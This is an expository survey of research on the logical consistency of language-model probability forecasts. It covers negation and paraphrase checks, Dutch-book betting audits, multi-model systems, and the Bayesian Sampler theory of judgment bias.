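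These figures are comparable because the same formula scores both checks, with 1 − b as the second estimate of A's probability in the negation check. Negating a question made o1-mini's answers barely more inconsistent than rewording it did. Its failures on negation are therefore no evidence of a particular problem with "not", and could have the same cause as its inconsistency between paraphrases.

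Some models, however, were less consistent on negation than on paraphrase. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed 43% of the negation tuples and 27% of the paraphrase tuples on the news questions, and its average arbitrage profit was 0.036 for negation and 0.013 for paraphrase. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering a separate set of questions about events up to 2028, its averages were 0.033 for negation and 0.014 for paraphrase. For these two models, negation seems to have caused errors beyond those from ordinary rewording.

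### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

Checks that need no outcomes would be especially useful if they showed which forecasters are accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average arbitrage profit with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column of this table, which is not from the paper, shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 50% to every question:

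| Check | o1-mini failures, website questions | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| Consequence | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| And-or | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
| And | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| Or | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
| But | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
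| Conditional | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| Double conditional | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |

The correlation of 0.92 for the conditional check is high, but it is based on few forecasters. The plots by Paleka and colleagues show 14 for the website questions and 12 for the news questions. These came from only nine models, some of which appear twice, with and without reasoning before the answer. Even if the forecasters were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.97 for this correlation, and from about −0.77 to 0.27 for the −0.36 for negation on the news questions. The data therefore show that consistency on negation was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions, but not that it goes with *worse* forecasts.

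General capability could produce such correlations without any direct link between consistency and accuracy. A more capable model may both know more about the world and be better at multiplying probabilities. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The arbitrage profit averaged over all ten checks correlated slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49, and the frequentist measure more strongly still, at 0.85 and 0.66. There were too few forecasters for the smaller of these differences to mean much.

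A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, although its forecasts contain no information and its Brier score is always 0.25. It passes negation because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and paraphrase because its answer never changes. It fails the conditional check because its answers for "A" and "B given A" imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "A and B", but it answers 0.5. It also fails the "but" and double conditional checks.

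On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails had an average correlation with accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.03 for the other seven. On the website questions, the averages were 0.63 and 0.41. This suggests that the best checks may work partly by penalizing forecasters that give answers near 50% when they know little. Such answers are also easier to keep consistent, since the arbitrage measure allows larger deviations near 50%.

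Two later studies each examine a single model instead of comparing different ones. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), additional training made an 8-billion-parameter model more accurate at forecasting. On the 2028 questions by Paleka and colleagues, its average arbitrage profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose by 46% on negation, from 0.043 to 0.063. A model can thus become better at forecasting while becoming less consistent on negation.

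*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the rule that Paleka and colleagues call expected evidence, mostly using synthetic problems with known answers. Within every model, answers with large violations of the rule tended to be inaccurate. Because the pattern appears within each model, differences in general capability between models cannot explain it. The difficulty of the problems might, since a hard problem can make a model both inaccurate and inconsistent. Consistency may therefore help identify which of a model's answers to distrust, even if it is a weak basis for ranking models. This does not show that enforcing consistency improves accuracy, and Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement when they tried it.

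### Whether current systems still fail

FutureSearch builds forecasting agents, which are models that search for and read dozens of pages before each forecast. It writes that frontier agents rarely fail plain logical checks outright, but it gives no failure rates. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about prediction markets, finding that most models correctly identified which outcomes were mutually exclusive and which contained others.

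*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger inconsistencies in a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the web. The mean squared miss on negation was 0.047, or typically about 22 percentage points. On questions from prediction markets it was 0.077, or about 28 points. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to occur, the total probability typically differed from 100% by about 47 points. Faulty questions probably don't explain these results, because the researchers checked 50 sets of each type by hand and found no errors.

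These results don't directly contradict FutureSearch's. Squaring the errors gives large ones a lot of weight, so a few extreme failures could account for much of the average. GPT-5.1 is also older than most of the models FutureSearch tested. Still, the results show that a capable model with access to evidence can fail to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to even roughly 1.

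Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten runs of the forecaster on each question, which reduced the squared error by 76% for negation but by only 21% for the sets of three or more outcomes. If the runs are independent, averaging ten removes 90% of the squared error due to random variation and none of the rest. On that assumption, randomness caused about 85% of the error on negation but only about a quarter of the error on the larger sets. A contradiction between two forecasts may be mostly due to randomness even when the same system has persistent inconsistencies between other forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found more incoherence among events with richer logical relationships.

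### Implausible combinations

FutureSearch considers plain logical checks too easy for its agents, so it looks for forecasts that are logically consistent but make no sense together. In its example, an agent gives an 8% probability that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% probability that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are consistent because the narrower event has the lower probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is about an 88% chance (7/8) that Austria will be among its targets.

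To measure inconsistency, a reviewing model compares an agent's forecasts on related questions and revises those that don't fit together. The score is the average number of percentage points by which it moves each forecast. FutureSearch scored nine agents this way on the same 1,430 yes/no questions. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a copy of the web saved before the events.

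The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision (0.96 points per question) and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Opus 5's training data extended closer to the dates of the questions than any other tested model's, but FutureSearch checked whether Opus 5 had already learned the outcomes and found no sign that it had.

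Nine agents is again a small sample, and some of them share a model. The order in the middle is also uncertain, because the four agents ranked just behind Opus 5 had Brier scores within 0.004 of one another. FutureSearch accepts that neither measure gives an exact ranking, but points out that consistency scores differed significantly for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, and Brier scores for only 22. However, separating more pairs shows only that a measure is precise. Average reply length, for example, might separate all 36 pairs without indicating which agents are more accurate.

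The measure also depends on the reviewing model's knowledge. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, its revisions tend to be larger for agents with worse forecasts, even if those forecasts are no less coherent. This could also explain why FutureSearch found that the revised forecasts were somewhat more accurate. A useful control would be to have the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones, then check whether these revisions predict accuracy as well as the original revisions do.

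Recognizing 8% and 7% as an implausible pair takes knowledge of geography and politics, so FutureSearch's measure is not a test of logical form. Changing the names in the statements would not change the result of a logical test, but the same two probabilities would look much less strange if the second question were about Moldova instead of Austria.

The example could become a logical test if the agent also estimated how likely Russia is to invade Austria, given that it invades some European country other than Ukraine. If the agent said 2%, its probability for Austria should be 8% × 2% = 0.16%, and its answer of 7% would fail the conditional check. This check compares only the agent's own answers, so no reviewer would have to judge what is plausible.

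## Betting audits of whole sets of forecasts

In an earlier example, three statements about which of Ann, Ben and Cara will come to a party each had a probability of 0.9, although at most two can be true. Checks on pairs of answers miss this contradiction, but a bettor can exploit it by selling a third of a $1 contract on each statement. The bettor receives 3 × 30 = 90 cents, pays out at most 67 cents, and keeps at least 23 cents whoever comes to the party.

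Paleka and colleagues tested selected rules on small groups of forecasts. Such tests can miss contradictions that involve many answers. A betting audit instead considers every possible combination of bets on all the answers. If no combination guarantees a profit, the answers break no rule of probability.

### De Finetti's theorem

This conclusion rests on Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that a finite set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent. If the set is coherent, some distribution over the outcomes produces all the probabilities, and every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution. Any combination of bets then also averages zero, so it cannot make money in every outcome. The converse, that an incoherent set always offers the bettor a guaranteed profit, is harder to prove. Andrews (2026) therefore notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model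 that passes the audit would also pass any further test of whether the same answers are coherent. New questions could still expose a contradiction. Adding them can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, because a bettor can ignore them.

Philosophers have long debated what a Dutch book shows about the person who is vulnerable to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned this vulnerability only in passing, which left his intention unclear. An audit uses the profit only as a measure of inconsistency among the forecasts, so it does not depend on how that debate is resolved.

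### Finding the most profitable bets

Researchers start by listing the outcomes that the events distinguish and recording which events occur in each one. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations of its returns over the previous 60 trading days. This table shows three of the events and a model's answers in a particularly incoherent case. A 1 means that the event occurs in that outcome:

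| Event | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The third probability should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher.

A bet's stake is the total that the two sides put in, which is $1 for a contract that pays $1. Write pᵢ for the model's probability of event i, bᵢ for the bettor's stake on it (negative if the bettor sells), and Mᵢⱼ for the entry in the table for event i and outcome j. The bettor's profit in outcome j is

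Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

A linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly, finds the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. The stakes, ignoring minus signs, may add up to at most 1, because otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every stake.

In the example, the best strategy is to buy a third of a contract on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a contract on the wide one. The bettor pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and receives 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one of the narrow ranges and pays out the same amount on the wide one. Otherwise, no contract pays. The profit is 0.0111 per unit of stake in every outcome.

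This profit is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent set. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them add up. No smaller adjustment would work, because the three changes must close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one must be a third of that gap or more.

In general, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. Suppose some coherent set differs from the model's probabilities by at most d for every event. If outcomes followed the distribution behind that set, a bet would gain at most d per unit staked on average, so no bet can guarantee more than d. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, shows that the bettor can guarantee the smallest such d. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic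 logic*, had already connected measures of inconsistency based on distance with those based on Dutch books.

Dragonevskiy's profits, reported earlier, are also on this scale. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 allow a profit of 0.05. The measure shows how much at least one answer must change, but not how many answers must change.

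### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days from late 2025 and two stocks for each, for a total of 100 "stock-days". Each prompt gave the stock's 60 previous returns but not its name. The four ranges in the table can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The researchers asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

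GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave about 345,500 of the 365,100 answers from the fifteen models tested. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed experiments because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. OpenAI also released it before the first sampled day, so it is unlikely to have learned the outcomes in training.

The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.002 per unit of stake, of which rounding to four decimals could account for at most 0.00005. The average profit against the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, was 0.199, which means that making its 14 answers coherent would typically require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

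More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. The training data of some models may also have included the sampled days.

The task may explain much of the correlation. Daily returns are hard to predict, so a good strategy is to estimate how often they fall in each range. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who always gave the long-run frequencies would score about 0.205, in the middle of the models' scores. These frequencies are also coherent, because the count for a wide range is the sum of the counts for its parts. Election forecasters have no comparable set of past cases to count, so the correlation could be weaker there.

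Incoherence also directly worsens the Brier score, because any incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced with a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. For Mistral Small 3.2, the improvement would be at least 0.199²/14 ≈ 0.003, or about 15% of the gap between the most and least accurate models. It would be larger if several of the 14 answers were far off.

### Linked events

Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks, then asked it about each stock separately and about 16 joint events, such as both returns falling below −1. Including the joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic experiment. Some increase was expected, because adding events can never lower the profit.

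They therefore also compared sets of equal size, each containing the four ranges for one stock and four joint events. In a "linked" set, the joint events pair the first stock falling below −1 with each of the second stock's four ranges, so their probabilities must add up to the probability that the first stock falls below −1. In a "dispersed" set, each joint event belongs to a different range of the first stock, so the rules of probability set only upper and lower limits. The average profit was 0.001 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

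A high profit on richly connected questions can reflect a stricter test rather than worse forecasts of linked events. The model answered every question separately, and the same 16 joint questions appear in both kinds of set. But the same errors cause more contradictions when the rules require an exact sum than when they allow a range.

### Changing the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single stock. Asking about an event and its complement in one query reduced the average profit, but pairing events that were more loosely related logically increased it. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the profit almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. So adding questions to the prompt helps if they are closely related, but can otherwise do harm.

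Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Most of its incoherence is therefore not random. Averaging helped much more with GPT-5.1's errors on negation in the study by Yuan and colleagues, so the result for one model and task may not apply to another.

The incoherence in the worked example may come from a counting mistake. To four decimals, the model's probabilities of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so it apparently counted how many of the 60 returns fell in each range. It counted 24 and 23 in the narrow ranges but 49 in the wide one, where it should have found 47. If that is what happened, the contradiction is little evidence of any underlying belief about the stock.

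Several other results fit this explanation. Giving the model the frequencies, which makes counting unnecessary, significantly reduced the profit. Asking about all 14 events at once requires only one count. Showing two stocks gives the model more numbers to confuse, and the profit rose even on questions about only one of them. Naming the company raised the profit slightly and adding a news headline raised it a lot, perhaps because the model then relied less on counting and more on a fresh judgment for each question. Telling the model to count and then apply its judgment also raised the profit considerably. One could test the explanation by checking how many answers are exact sixtieths and whether the contradictions among them match counting errors.

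Irrelevant remarks had the most striking effect. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and at least six of them significantly increased incoherence, by as much as a factor of ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

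A slight pull toward 70% is enough to produce a tenfold increase. Suppose that without the note, a model would give an event 0.40 and its complement 0.60, and that the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04 and allow a profit of 0.02.

Whether this response is a mistake is debatable. The person's "70%" refers to whichever event the question is about, so the person tells the model in one session that the event is likely and in another that its complement is. If the model gives the hunch a little weight each time, its answers rest on different evidence and need not be coherent with each other. This does not excuse its response to the coffee, or to another note, which mentioned that the person's phone battery was at 70%.

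### Separate chats and one conversation

*From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that models are more coherent on real-world forecasts when they can see related questions. The study used 30 scenarios based on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions. Ten scenarios paired a statement with its negation, ten paired two wordings of the same question, and ten used a series of six thresholds, such as whether Nvidia's share price would fall below $150, $140 and so on down to $100.

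When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked related questions one after another in the same chat, it fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The rate also fell a lot for Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that does not reason before answering.

The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent common representation to draw on in separate chats. Within one chat, however, a model can calculate its second answer from the first, even if the first was a random guess. This is why Goldstein made an exception for single conversations. Good results within one chat therefore show that the models can do the arithmetic, but not that they have a stable estimate.

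A model that gives inconsistent answers across chats may still have a common estimate behind them, with wording or random variation shifting each reply. The researchers used a setting that makes replies vary, and their comparison does not separate this variation from a lasting contradiction.

Reversing the order of the questions would help test whether a model has a stable estimate, since a stable estimate would produce similar answers in either order. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. If the model is asked both questions in one chat and simply subtracts its first answer from 100%, its probability of a blockade or quarantine will be 35% when the first question comes first and 12% when the second does. The answers within each chat would be coherent, but the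 two chats would differ by 23 percentage points.

### Counting contradictions and measuring them

*From Prompts to Posteriors* counted every deviation as a violation, however small. These are some of its examples for a statement and its negation, with the guaranteed profit per unit of stake added:

| Statement | Model | Statement | Negation | Total | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins in 2028 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 55% | 105% | 0.025 |
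| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 88% | 123% | 0.115 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan | Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 80% | 95% | 0.025 |
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan | Qwen 2.5 32B | 20% | 90% | 110% | 0.050 |

Each row counts as one violation, although the largest profit is more than four times the smallest. The researchers argue that size doesn't matter because a bettor can make any guaranteed profit as large as desired by raising the stakes. That is true for a bettor with unlimited stakes, but someone who uses the forecasts to make decisions will usually be misled more by an error of 23 points than by one of 5.

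The number of forecast sets judged incoherent also depends on the minimum guaranteed profit required. Andrews and Sarkar could guarantee a profit of at least 0.001 against GPT-OSS-120B on 48 of the 100 stock-days, but a profit of at least 0.01 on only 6. One could truthfully report either that the model was incoherent about half the time or that it was almost always close to coherent.

Counts are also hard to compare between rules. A series of six thresholds has five steps, and the series fails if the probabilities move the wrong way at any of them. If this happened independently at 13% of steps, about half of all series would fail.

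Counting every deviation also turns small differences in meaning into violations. For example, Qwen 2.5 32B gave a 70% probability that courts would "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots and a 60% probability that they would "strike down" the restrictions, which counts as a violation. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a higher probability for "block" is reasonable. Similarly, Elon Musk could leave his post as Tesla's chief executive without being "removed", so the probabilities that he will be removed and that he will still hold the post may add up to less than 100%.

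### Systems made of several models

Some AI systems divide a question among several models or tools, each of which receives only its own part. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how such a system can be incoherent even if each part is coherent. In one example, four models each estimated the probability that the largest stock-market debut by an American AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The sectors were infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else, so the probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50.

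A single probability between 0 and 1 cannot be incoherent on its own, so testing the four models separately would have found nothing wrong. Kotawala proves that coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole only if no rule connects the answers of different parts. If a rule does connect them, some answers that are coherent within each part will contradict one another when combined. The theorem doesn't give the frequency of these contradictions.

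To find out, Kotawala simulated systems built from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. The simulation first adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent, then assigned each question at random to one of the four models. The 1,876 combined sets came from questions by Paleka and colleagues and from Polymarket, a prediction market. The share that was incoherent depended on the rule:

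| Relation between the questions | Incoherent sets |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes occurs | 94% |
| Negation | 66% |
| Disjunction | 43% |
| Conjunction | 33% |

The failure rate for negation pairs was 66%, close to the maximum of about 75%. The maximum is that low because, with four models, both questions in a pair go to the same model a quarter of the time, and its answers are then coherent by construction. Two models rarely give exactly matching estimates, so almost any exact rule that connects their answers will fail. Disjunctions and conjunctions fail less often because their rules allow a range of values.

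These contradictions are mostly disagreements between forecasters. A bettor could also profit from two human experts with different opinions, even if neither is irrational. Andrews recommends testing a model's coherence within one fixed role because it is unclear whether probabilities given in different roles should agree. But a user who receives one combined forecast still has numbers that cannot all be right.

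Disagreement between different models causes only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala repeated the simulation with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of the four models, between 22% and 60% of the average incoherence remained, depending on the rule. Kotawala measures incoherence by the straight-line distance to the nearest coherent set, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the answers. In the startup example, lowering each of the four probabilities by about 0.375 would make them coherent, so the distance is about √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75, compared with 0.375 on Andrews and Sarkar's scale.

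The contradictions were smaller but no less common with more capable models. Kotawala repeated the test on the Polymarket questions with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The share of incoherent sets rose from 94% to 98%, but the average distance fell by 39%, from 0.118 to 0.072.

Telling the models about the rule helped only partly. For 20 sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, Kotawala showed each model the full list of outcomes, the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and the other models' earlier answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but every set remained incoherent. The timing of the answers may partly explain why results within a single chat were near-perfect and these were not. In a chat, each new answer can take account of the previous ones, whereas Kotawala's models all revised at once, using answers that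 the others were also about to change. If two models both say 0.6 and each lowers its answer to 0.4 to accommodate the other, the total goes from 1.2 to 0.8, which is just as far from 1.

In another experiment, Kotawala let a planning model consult the others any number of times and then submit all the probabilities itself. When the planner was a frontier reasoning model, none of 200 results was incoherent, and it consulted the other models nearly seven times per question.

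## Repeated questioning: random variation and lasting inconsistency

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that parliament will pass a bill and 0.50 that it will not. If the model's answers to the two questions average 0.55 and 0.45, both happened to be 0.05 above average this time. If they average 0.60 and 0.50, the contradiction will persist however often the questions are repeated. A single pair of answers fits both cases, but repeating the questions can distinguish them, because averaging many answers shrinks the random errors and leaves any lasting contradiction.

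Random variation alone can produce noticeable contradictions. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) compared two runs of a forecaster built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, using different random seeds. The two runs' forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, even though each forecast was already the median of five. Even if this forecaster were coherent on average, its probabilities for a statement and its negation would typically add up to about 0.06 more or less than 1.

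Other systems vary less. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers asked a model for 6,075 forecasts, three times each with the same input, and about 96% of the variance lay between different survey responses rather than between repeats. Answers can still contradict each other when this share is high. If a set of probabilities had an overall standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the remaining 4% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 4 points between repeats.

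Repeating an identical prompt does not reveal the effect of its wording. Jev's answers to two scenarios reversed completely when Imperatrice and colleagues swapped the options, but someone who repeated only one version would have seen the same answer every time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore separates variation between questions, between wordings and between repeats. Averaging over more questions, wordings or repeats reduces the error from that source, but does not remove the effect of fixed choices such as the model or the scoring method.

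Asking a model for several estimates in one reply does not show how much its answers would vary if it were asked repeatedly in separate conversations, because it has its earlier estimates in context as it writes each new one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it is that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2%. In a separate request for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

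### Sums that should equal zero

In an early study, Zhu and Griffiths repeated their questions and also combined the answers to related ones. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B", "A but not B", "B but not A" and "A or B". They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero if the probabilities are consistent.

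Three of these combinations are shown below. The surplus is the number of added terms minus the number of subtracted ones:

| Combination | Surplus | Result if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 |

In all four models, the results rose further above zero as the surplus grew, as they do in people. The larger model in each family deviated less. Random errors that were too high as often as too low would have averaged out over the 24 pairs, so the errors must have tended in one direction.

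The last column shows that even a very simple way of answering can produce this pattern. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who gave the same answer to every question would deviate similarly. A model that moved each sensible estimate partway toward 0.5 would also do so.

They also sent each prompt five times at a setting that lets replies vary. The answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1. This pattern also matches human data, but it is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because answers that average 0.02 have little room to vary on a scale that stops at 0.

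### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths drew on a theory of human judgment to explain these patterns. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and then adjusting the result toward 0.5. The adjustment is sensible when there are few cases. For example, someone who remembers only one flight, a late one, should not conclude that every flight is late.

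Suppose the underlying probability of an event is p and the person draws N mental samples, in S of which the event happens. The person also has a symmetric prior, which works like b extra cases in which the event happens and b in which it does not. The estimate is

(S + b) / (N + 2b).

On average S is Np, so the average estimate is

(Np + b) / (N + 2b).

With one late flight and b = 1, the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1.

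The second combination in the table, P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), is zero if the underlying probabilities are coherent, so the parts of the estimates that contain p cancel. Each added term also contributes b/(N + 2b), and each subtracted term removes the same amount. The average deviation is therefore b/(N + 2b) multiplied by the surplus of added terms over subtracted terms, which is one here.

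With N = 8 and b = 1, this is 1/10 per surplus term. For example, let the underlying probabilities be 0.5 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.7 for "A or B". The average estimates are:

- A: (8 × 0.5 + 1)/10 = 0.50
- "B but not A": (8 × 0.2 + 1)/10 = 0.26
- "A or B": (8 × 0.7 + 1)/10 = 0.66

The result is 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. Asking again and averaging the answers would only bring the result closer to 0.10, so in this model the incoherence persists. Someone who knew N and b could recover the underlying probabilities. For example, an average answer of 0.26 implies an underlying probability of (0.26 × 10 − 1)/8 = 0.2.

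The incoherence comes from using the same prior for every question. Zhu and colleagues note that a prior spread over the possible combinations of A and B would remove it. In the example, the two extra cases could be divided equally among the four combinations, half a case each. "A" would then get one extra favorable case, "B but not A" half a case and "A or B" one and a half. The average estimates would be 0.50, 0.21 and 0.71, so the first two would add up to the third. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may still use one simple prior because it is often unclear whether a real event counts as a single event or a conjunction.

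It is much less certain that any of this describes a language model, and Zhu and Griffiths offer the link as a conjecture. They treat predicting the next word as a kind of Bayesian averaging over possible underlying probabilities, and assume that the model's most likely numerical answer is close to that average. This assumption fails in Goldstein's example, where the model's most likely answers are far from its averages.

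### A rival with the same averages

The noise theory in *Surprisingly Rational* also pulls estimates toward 0.5. If a person misreads each remembered case with probability d, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d)p + d.

This average equals the Bayesian Sampler's if d = b/(N + 2b). With N = 8 and b = 1, for example, the two are the same when the misreading rate d is 10%. The average answers to the questions that Zhu and Griffiths asked therefore can't distinguish the theories, however many answers are averaged.

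The variation between repeated answers can distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from the rival theory, even when both predict the same average. If an event has an underlying probability of 0, none of the Bayesian Sampler's eight samples contains it, so the estimate is (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1 every time. Under the rival theory, the average is also 0.1, but each answer depends on how many cases the person happens to misread, so the answers vary with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

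In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues used this difference to analyze four experiments in which people answered each question three times. Variation across the repeated answers shrank toward zero before the average answer reached 0 or 1, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts. This pattern was clear for the groups as a whole but in only a minority of individuals.

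Zhu and Griffiths concede that their results for language models do not clearly favor either theory. Applying Sundh and colleagues' test to models would also require care, because models tend to write round numbers. A model that rounds every small estimate to 5% will show no variation in those estimates, whatever process produced them.

Random noise can also make a coherent reasoner commit the conjunction fallacy. If "A and B" is almost as likely as A, the estimate for "A and B" will sometimes be higher by chance. In the simple version of the noise theory, this can happen at most half the time. Explaining a higher rate requires another assumption, such as more noise in judgments of conjunctions, which pulls them more strongly toward 0.5. Repeating the question therefore helps here too, because occasional errors may only be noise, whereas a model that nearly always ranks the conjunction above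 its part has a lasting bias of some kind.

### Negation needs another explanation

Under the Bayesian Sampler, the average estimates for a statement and its negation are (Np + b)/(N + 2b) and (N(1 − p) + b)/(N + 2b). Their sum is

(N + 2b) / (N + 2b) = 1.

The prior raises the small probability of a statement by as much as it lowers the large probability of its negation. With N = 8, b = 1 and p = 0.2, the averages are 0.26 for the statement and 0.74 for its negation.

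A symmetric pull toward 0.5 therefore cannot explain a steady gap on negation, such as in Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, where GPT-5.4's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 110% on average. One possible explanation is a prior that favors whichever outcome the question names. If the prior adds 1.5 cases for that outcome and 0.5 against it, the total with N = 8 is (8 + 3)/10 = 1.10. This total does not depend on the probability p, so the gap should be the same for likely and unlikely events.

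Asymmetric priors have some precedent in people. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* describes dice experiments in which some people's answers leaned toward a value other than 0.5. But for language models, an asymmetric prior is so far little more than a mathematical description of a tendency to affirm. Researchers could test for one by varying how much evidence the model has. An asymmetric prior should make the gap shrink steadily as N grows, whereas adding a few points to every answer would leave the gap unchanged.

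### Three wordings of the same question

In the October 2026 study *Latent Coherence*, which tested seven models on the expected-evidence rule, Peter Potash also separated noise from persistent incoherence. In one item, a prompt reports what several newspapers have written about whether a textile plant will close, along with each newspaper's track record. The model must infer whether one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is a careful or a careless source. The correct probabilities are:

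| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| The *Gazette* is careful | 0.258 |
| The plant closes, if the *Gazette* is careful | 0.114 |
| The plant closes, if the *Gazette* is careless | 0.374 |
| The plant closes | 0.307 |

The last number follows from the others: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the value calculated from its other answers.

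The difference between the two, called the residual, is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but fewer near 0% or 100%. If a model answered 0.35 directly and got everything else right, its residual would be about 0.20. A positive residual means the direct answer is too high relative to the other answers.

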